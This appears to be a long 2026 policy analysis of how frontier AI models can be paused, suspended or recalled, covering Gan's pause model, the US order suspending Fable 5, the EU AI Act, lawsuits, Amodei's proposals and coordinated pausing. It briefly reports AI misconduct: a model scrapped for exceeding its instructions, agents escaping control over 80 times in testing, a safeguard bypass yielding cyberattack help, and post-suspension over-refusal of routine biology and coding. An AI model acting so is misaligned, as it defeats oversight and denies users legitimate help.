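Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the company's delays. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. It is one day's trading in a share that had been on the market for 11 days, and other news may have moved the price. The training delay was already in the October prospectus, so it was not news to investors. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, which could have pleased shareholders for reasons other than caution.

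The reaction to a training delay is also almost no evidence of what withdrawing a product would cost. The pause in general releases is more relevant to revenue, but investors could hardly estimate lost sales for unnamed models. Amodei's estimate of what the Mythos hold cost is better evidence, though he is an interested party.

### How long a leader can stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leader can pause before a follower catches up. The leader and follower are countries, and the pause applies to capability research, so the model does not cover customers who switch products. It does quantify the concern that restraint only changes who leads.

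The follower progresses in two ways. It does its own research, and it also learns from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps most when the follower is far behind. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Here a is progress from the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after:

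T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Suppose a leader stops when it is 100 points ahead of a follower. The follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes another 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower gains only 10 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and little more than 3.4 near the end. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, twice as long as the leader's six-month lead suggests.

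In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as the follower gains computing power and better AI. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and calculates that diffusion would have to be 81% of the follower's initial progress for the two to be consistent.

In this scenario, the benefit of a unilateral pause depends on whether the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 29% when the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort into safety. A 12-month pause by both lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. If both programmes instead run to completion, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The leader also can't pause for longer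 than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it, while a mutual pause can continue.

Milder restraint can increase the risk. One rule Gan tests makes AI researchers use a model from some months earlier, which is similar to Anthropic's 14-day wait but much stronger. When the leader is considered alone, the rule lowers its probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 87%, because the rule slows the leader most at the end, when both countries have dangerous systems and the follower can catch up. This result also depends on who is assumed to end the danger. If both programmes run to completion, the rule lowers the probability slightly, from 99% to 97%.

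Restricting deployment could also slow diffusion by limiting distillation, in which rivals collect a released model's answers and train their own models on them. Transformer reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts for this purpose. Gan's paper does not examine this benefit, but in his model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Nobody knows how much diffusion happens through distillation, so the real gain could be much smaller.

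### When a mutual pause can last

Gan then asks when both countries would willingly keep to a pause. He gives each outcome a value, shown here with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do even better by advancing while the other waits, so without monitoring both race. Monitoring can change this if it uncovers a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. Both countries are then back in the race, with its value of 1.0.

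A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is detected in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. This standard is modest, because a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

The amount of monitoring required depends on the response window, the time a country has to discover a secret advance and act on it. If the follower makes the advance, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Under Gan's cost assumptions, monitoring reaches this limit when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

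The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. He also assumes diminishing returns, so a secret programme launched then could do research only about four times as fast as one launched at the start. The visible gap in capability stays the same, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

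| Assumption | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk during cooperation by 32%. He applies that cut to an assumed 10% risk, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up.

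Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. The baseline fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last month in which a pause can hold could be 12.4. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, even though the leader in his simulation would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. With the simulation's own risks, which are much higher, a pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

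More generally, similar rivals have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need for diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, no pause between them could hold even at the start, though halving the cost would make one possible. Leading American developers may be closer to this case than to Gan's baseline, since they are often only a few months apart. The model omits customers, courts, a shared government and much else that matters between companies, but it suggests that a pause among close competitors would need low monitoring costs from its first day.

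## Government orders to cut access

Developers in 2026 were reluctant to withdraw released models from paying customers, but on 12 June the United States government made Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

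Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a much smaller group, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive required the company to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

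The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to get information about conducting a cyberattack. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, officials called Amodei about it and later complained that he had argued against a shutdown and had not taken the problem seriously enough.

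Anthropic thought the government's evidence was far too weak. The government had described it only verbally, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models could find them too. Before the launch, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant, and argued that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow bypass would therefore stop nearly every new frontier release.

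The public knows the government's evidence mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound trivial. But Anthropic's argument about the standard doesn't depend on how it described the evidence. If every model has some narrow bypass, the government can't tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one by finding a bypass.

Anthropic's staff met the administration in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of selected government organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend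 access* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic blocked it from answering some further cybersecurity requests, as part of its agreement with the government, and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to the weaker model and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. During the suspension, thezvi had argued that the fix the government wanted would inevitably remove much of the model's coding ability, because attackers and defenders rely on the same skill. The complaints partly support him, though Anthropic's account suggests a smaller loss than he feared.

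### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to cut off only them, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* notes that Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. A billing address or bank card doesn't establish nationality.

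Orders to cut access are harder to follow when people use a model through other firms' software. Greenberg Traurig warns that an export control may cover API calls, internal company tools and autonomous agents as well as people who log in directly. Suppose a Texan company builds a coding assistant on Fable 5 and one of its engineers is Indian. Anthropic sees requests from an American customer and may not know who typed them. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export", so the engineer's use might still break the order.

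Even a good identity check would have left many violations. If a model had 120 million users who were foreign nationals (an invented figure), a check that blocked 99% of them would still let through 1.2 million. A developer can accept that error rate when it is trying to reduce misuse, but an order to suspend "all" access allows no errors.

Anthropic could more easily have applied the rule to its own staff, since an employer normally knows its employees' nationalities. In its statement, Anthropic said it removed access for all users, which leaves unclear whether American employees could still use the models internally.

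The episode is good evidence that a developer can switch off a closed model within hours, but weaker evidence of how long it takes to arrange selective access. The first approved organisations waited 14 days, but negotiation, rather than technical work, may have taken up much of that time. A developer that already verified its users, as OpenAI does for Daybreak, could respond to a narrower order more quickly if it had recorded the attribute the order specified. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to permit identity checks. thezvi thought the company was preparing for whatever the export controls might require, and did not expect it to check everyone. Identity checks would reduce privacy, because millions of harmless users would have to hand over documents so that the company could exclude a few.

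Nationality is also a poor predictor of who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing, rising 38% from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* That growth makes a severe and lasting loss of business unlikely, but revenue might have grown faster without the suspension, and the company-wide total doesn't show how many customers moved to a rival or how many products broke.

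Customers also had little time to become dependent on Fable 5, and few firms could have redesigned their products around it in three days. Software that automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model might still have failed, a risk Greenberg Traurig raises.

Anthropic also had a strong fallback. Opus 4.8 was the best model still available during the suspension, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which thezvi cited at the time. Customers who wanted the most capable model therefore had a reason to stay with Anthropic, although GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper and faster. A developer whose second-best model trailed its rivals' models would be more likely to lose customers.

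The fallback also makes the order's benefit harder to see. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.8 and other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If that is right, sending users to those models did almost nothing to reduce the danger the government had identified. The switch may have reduced other dangers, since Fable 5 was substantially more capable overall.

Orders to cut access may also harm the United States later. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government began assessing what it would lose if American companies cut off its access to frontier models, partly because of the Fable 5 order. Britain already planned to spend £1.1 billion on AI hardware and £500 million on a fund for its own AI industry. If allies decide they can't rely on access to American models, they will have more reason to build alternatives, which the United States could not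 shut off with a later order.

### Powers that already exist

The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. Export controls can take effect quickly, as the June order showed, and they can restrict internal deployment because they cover access by the company's foreign employees. But export law regulates who receives a technology, so it is badly suited to a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. It would also do little about an agent that escapes from a test conducted by American staff.

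Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. In the Act's definitions, which refer to AI systems, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall can include disabling a system for those who already have it.

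The Commission would normally take other steps before making such a request. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The Commission's AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Otherwise, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

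The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' procedural rights normally include at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, though it can act sooner in an emergency. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

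The European procedure would address most of Anthropic's complaints about the June order, because the provider would normally see the concern, respond to it and have a chance to propose a fix. But it is slower, which matters if a model is helping someone carry out an attack. It also applies only to the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep serving it everywhere else.

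### What the lawsuits of November 2026 ask for

A court can also order a company to stop. On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the nonprofits are asking for an immediate injunction to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

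The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. For example, Anthropic told financial regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

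An injunction on these terms would impose a hold without taking any current model from its users. It would also set a different ceiling for each company. A defendant whose best model was far ahead could keep selling it while the others could not legally catch up, and a developer the plaintiffs had not sued could overtake all of them. The court would need a way to compare capability, which even the companies have found difficult. A strict ceiling could also block safety improvements. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its instructions, for example, the better-behaved replacement was also more capable than the model then on sale.

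California's suit against OpenAI, filed in the same court on 16 November, is mainly about how the company develops and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face break-in was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations.

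California is seeking injunctions that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the injunctions are probably the greater threat. They could restrict testing and internal use without affecting ChatGPT's customers.

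OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Its objection has some force, because a company that investigates itself thoroughly and reports 80 incidents gives a prosecutor more material than one that doesn't look. Courts could reduce this problem by giving credit for disclosure when they set penalties.

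Both cases were at an early stage in mid-November, and no court had ruled on the allegations. Other states had already sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the nonprofits filed their case, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

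### What Amodei wants Congress to do

On 10 June, Amodei called for a government power to block or reverse model releases. Two days later, the government used export law to do much the same to his company. He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that a government agency or licensed private organisations test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework added civil penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeat offenders.

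In October, Anthropic sent Congress a much more cautious draft bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained the confidential text, and a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies". *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, sets out the details. The November essay went further than either earlier proposal, because it would let the authorities stop training and internal use as well as a release.

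| | June essay and framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Deployment, including of a released model | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk in any of the four areas | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Unacceptable risk to society, or capabilities above a threshold without matching safeguards |
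| Who decides | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Authorities following a clear procedure |
| State laws | Stay unless Congress is at least as strict | Some give way | States may go further in most areas |

The October draft would have made the Fable 5 order very hard to justify. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the model posed a large and near-term risk, and it could not have relied on an unexplained letter. All other federal agencies would have lost the power to suspend a model. The high threshold would also protect models more dangerous than Fable 5 seems to have been from suspension. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers had disclosed caused damage on that scale. The test concerns foreseeable harm, so a judge could act before a disaster, but a developer could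 cite that record as evidence that its next model was safe enough.

The last principle in the November essay makes permission to train or deploy a highly capable model depend on its safeguards, Mynavi News reports. Lawmakers could instead slow development by capping the computing power each company uses for research. A cap is easier to measure and doesn't require a regulator to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. But it slows careful and careless developers equally, and a company can get around part of it by using its chips more efficiently. Blocking models that lack safeguards rewards companies that build safeguards, so it is the better rule if regulators can tell good safeguards from bad, which they may not yet be able to do. thezvi supports mandatory testing but notes that the major developers already test their models, and he doubts that an audit would stop any of them unless the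 law specified what happens after a failure.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. This would give developers a reason to keep looking for faults after government approval.

### Who would control the power to block

The most common criticism of these proposals is regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its regulator to its own advantage. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says that Amodei uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn reports that Amodei replies that he tries to write rules that slow the largest companies and favour smaller ones. The June framework partly supports Amodei's claim. According to Baker Botts, it covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above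 $1 billion.

Those limits would spare a start-up, but not a large company that publishes its weights. Such a company can't reverse a release, so a regulator would have to approve the model permanently or block it before publication. A power to recall models therefore favours companies that keep theirs closed, as Anthropic does, even though Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models.

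Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict what a new model might do, so case-by-case review could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their objection is more serious than Sacks's if tests are as weak as they believe. It supports a stricter rule, such as the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. But regulators would face the same measurement problem in deciding which systems counted as superintelligent or advanced.

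Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had backed and that it contained none of the essay's main ideas. Amodei has promised to make the five principles one of his priorities. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it publicly.

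Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains in comments reproduced by Freedom Bunker that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the regulator. This is unfair, because Amodei asks in his June essay for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The events that followed show why such protection matters. The government gave Anthropic no written reasons for the June order. It had also been in a dispute with the company since at least February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that the order was a punishment, but nobody could rule that out under a procedure without published reasons.

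Requiring a judge's approval would make these orders harder to abuse, but it would also delay them. One compromise would be an emergency order that takes effect at once and expires after a few days unless a judge renews it. If the government's case against Fable 5 was as weak as Anthropic claims, such a rule might have ended the suspension in the first week.

The administration has emphasised foreign competition as an objection. Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and expects China to refuse similar limits. A predictable queue is less damaging than it sounds. A 90-day review delays every release by 90 days, but the developer can train the next model in the meantime, so the American lead in released models shrinks only once. Blocking a model indefinitely, or stopping its training, could eliminate the lead. According to InfoCom, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than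 6 to 12 months and wants to protect it by stopping exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off China's remote access to data centres. These controls would give American regulators more time, but they can't help against a foreign model that is already good enough to be dangerous.

In September, before the November essay, Senate negotiators were already drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Democrats have since won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A stricter law will have a better chance from January, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large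 enough to override a presidential veto. Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and help China catch up.

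## Agreements between companies and between states

Developers can restrict their models together without waiting for Congress. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that whenever one developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model, all frontier developers should pause work on similar models. Unlike a general moratorium, which would stop all developers on a set date, this pause would start only after a model failed a test and would cover only models like that one.

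### Coordinated pausing

The scheme has five steps. A developer or an outside auditor tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

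The scheme does require every participating developer to restrict access to models already in service if they resemble the one that failed, so participants may not publish the weights of frontier models. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify how much developers must restrict access, so removing one tool might be enough. They also leave open what makes two models similar. Their suggested criteria include architecture, size, training data and compute. Developers often keep these details secret, and they are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

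Suppose three developers use the same auditor. On 1 March the auditor finds that Developer A's unreleased model can break into well-defended systems unaided. Developer A stops training the model, cuts it off from the internet and tightens security around its weights. Because Developer A also sells an older model built in much the same way, it stops letting unvetted customers use that model to run code.

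The next day the auditor notifies Developers B and C. B sells a model of about the same size, trained on similar data, so B has to restrict it and stop training its successor, even though the model has never failed a test. C's models are much smaller, so C carries on. By 1 May, A has found out why its model failed and added safeguards. The model now passes the harder tests, so the auditor lets A resume.

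By then, B has restricted a product for two months because of a fault in someone else's model, and some of its customers may have moved to C. B could reasonably have asked the auditor in March to test its model for the same skill. A pass would have been reassuring but not conclusive. That remaining uncertainty is a good reason to restrict similar models for the first few days, but a much weaker reason to keep them restricted for two months.

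OpenAI's announcement on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities resembled the third step. Rivals learned of the danger, as they would have under the scheme, but the announcement did not oblige them to restrict their own models or even check whether they had the same capability.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who runs it.

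| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, by publishing its test results | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
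| Legal duty | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start and the least reliable, because public pressure may not deter a company that expects a model to be very profitable. A contract adds penalties, but a developer can break it and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could instead make pausing a condition of membership, and each company would then make its promise to the Forum rather than to its competitors.

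Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor best balances what would be good for society with what developers might accept. Its tests would be consistent, and it would have no product to protect. Companies may still refuse to let one organisation decide when they can sell a model. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett favour a legal duty, because only that would give an elected government a part in the decision. It would take time to pass, though, and developers would lobby to weaken it.

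All four versions give developers some reason to cheat. A developer can train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. It may also want to trigger a pause, either to catch up if it is behind or to delay its rivals if it is ahead. The paper's remedies are secret test questions, transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. But the scheme also gives developers a reason to share their safety research with each other, because any developer's failure can interrupt everyone's work.

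A pause can also lead to a jump in capabilities when it ends, if researchers keep improving their methods while large training runs are on hold. Alaga and Schuett conclude that the restrictions have to slow capabilities research as well as deployment. An agreement that only kept models away from customers would not slow that research.

Some of the paper's assumptions have become less plausible. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought concerns about China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected Chinese companies to have little incentive to build frontier models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations now thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, and three years later no group of developers has tried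 it.

### The problem of competition law

Alaga and Schuett see competition law as the most worrying obstacle. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts may not accept the defence that an anticompetitive agreement served the public interest.

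An agreement to restrict models already on sale probably carries more antitrust risk than an agreement to delay training. Companies that jointly withdraw a product reduce supply, and if customers then pay more for what remains, the agreement looks like a cartel whatever its purpose. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits on log-perplexity, and that agreement could also raise antitrust problems.

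The paper suggests several precautions. Developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with one another. They could warn each other about a dangerous capability without mentioning plans to pause or encouraging others to pause. They should keep commercially sensitive information to themselves and avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part. They could also communicate only through an auditor. This is not a complete defence, because American courts have found illegal conspiracies among competitors who coordinated through a shared intermediary.

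These precautions weaken the scheme, because a developer that can't say whether it will pause gives its rivals little assurance that they won't be pausing alone. Alaga and Schuett mention a better solution, a limited exemption of the kind governments have granted to other industries. A legal duty to pause would also work, because the companies would be obeying a regulator rather than agreeing with each other.

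### Matching steps without a treaty

Rivals can also cooperate without signing anything. One takes a limited step, announces it and invites the other to match it. It can then go further if the other does, or reverse the step if not. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this approach for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and advised starting with steps that would not endanger the side taking them.

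A developer might, for example, stop its public agents from logging in to other people's systems for 30 days, and offer to continue if its main rival did the same. If the rival refused, the developer would have lost some sales for a month and could let its agents log in again. But the offer would encourage a competitor to restrict its product, which Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to do, though governments don't have this problem.

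The best-known precedent is between governments. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

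These announcements took thousands of warheads out of service quickly. The United States had completed its withdrawals by July 1992, a little over nine months after Bush's speech. By comparison, negotiators had spent about nine years on the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed in July 1991.

Moving this quickly meant that the announcements provided for no inspections or data exchange, so the United States never established how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had at the start or how many Russia later destroyed. Decades afterwards, American officials were still accusing Russia of breaking some of its promises. Russia denied it, and no inspector had the right to settle the dispute. The promises were also only political, so either government could abandon them without having to withdraw from a treaty.

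In 1991 each government had reasons to act even if the other did nothing. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and weapons scattered across its republics were a danger to Moscow as well as to Washington. Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose as Soviet forces left Eastern Europe. The precedent is therefore most encouraging for restrictions that a developer has its own reasons to make, such as keeping its most sensitive model in fewer data centres to protect the weights, and less so for giving up a profitable product.

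A restriction on a public model is easier to check than a promise about warheads, but internal use is hard to check, like warheads in a closed depot.

### How OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge

AI companies' clearest attempt to take matching steps began in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

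OpenAI has kept only part of this promise. The evaluators get access to unreleased models, training data and some researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

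More importantly here, the agreements also fall short of the pledge because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI promised to suspend an internal model, the evaluators might happen to notice that it was still running, but they would not be responsible for checking. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners.

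Altman's promise was hard to enforce because "employee-level access" had no agreed meaning. OpenAI could also connect the programme to a weaker commitment, the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments supported its promises under that accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. A reciprocal offer about deployment would need much more precise terms, such as the model, users, tools and dates it covers.

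This exchange is also weak evidence that developers would match each other's restrictions. OpenAI gives up some confidentiality and staff time by admitting a few evaluators, but it would lose customers by restricting a model.

### What companies have signed

The Seoul commitments contain the most direct promise about deployment. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

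The companies made this promise voluntarily, and each chose its own thresholds. Three of the 12 policies that METR compared had no conditions for halting deployment, the most important part of the promise. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only in certain competitive situations, whereas the Seoul promise has no exception for competition. Anthropic faced no penalty for the change because the commitments include none.

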